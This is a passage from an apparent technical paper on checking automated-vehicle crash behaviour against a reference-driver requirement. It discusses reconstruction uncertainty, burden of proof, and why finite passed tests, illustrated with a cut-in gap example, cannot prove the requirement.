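Uncertainty also complicates the strict reading, since a different reference run may avoid the collision in each reconstruction. In the example of the broken-down lorry, suppose the record fits both the scenario in which only swerving avoids a collision and the one in which only braking does. The vehicle broke the strict requirement in both, because each has a reaction that avoids the collision. An assessor who looked for a single reaction that works in both would find none and miss the breach.

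Even perfect sensors can't record what the other car would have done without the crash. In the cut-in, a vehicle that starts braking after 1.6 s makes contact after about 2.5 s, but the slowest reference driver needs about 2.8 s to match the other car's speed. The simulation therefore has to assume how the other car moves for the remaining 0.3 s or so. If the other car holds its speed, this driver avoids a collision. If it brakes at 7.6 m/s² from the moment of the recorded contact, this driver hits it, which excuses the vehicle under the lenient reading. Replaying the recorded movement doesn't solve the problem, because the crash affects how the other car moves after contact.

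Some of these uncertainties shrink as an investigation proceeds. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the American accident investigators' account of the Santa Monica collision, says its information is preliminary and may change. Others, such as a following driver's policy, may remain no matter how long the recording is. A rule that compares policies therefore has to state who bears the burden of proof when the requirement is broken in some reconstructions but not others.

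### Why passed tests leave the claim unproved

A drive with no collision or an excused collision can't break the requirement, but no finite number of such drives rules out a breach in the next one. Finkbeiner and colleagues prove this for every formula with only "for all" quantifiers, except those true of every system. Chalupa and colleagues extend the result to formulas in which generated traces follow the observed ones, so it covers both readings here.

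In the earlier cut-in, the automated vehicle needs a gap of 18.58 m to avoid a crash and the reference driver needs 18.08 m. Suppose an assessor tests both at every whole-metre gap from 1 to 100 m. Both crash at gaps up to 18 m and neither crashes from 19 m, so the vehicle passes all 100 tests. It still breaks the requirement at 18.3 m, where it crashes and the reference driver does not.

Tests prove the requirement only if they cover every case it covers. They can do this if the range contains finitely many scenarios and the vehicle always behaves the same way in each, or if a separate proof extends the results from the tested cases to the rest. The single test at the smallest gap where the reference driver avoids a collision is an example of the second approach.
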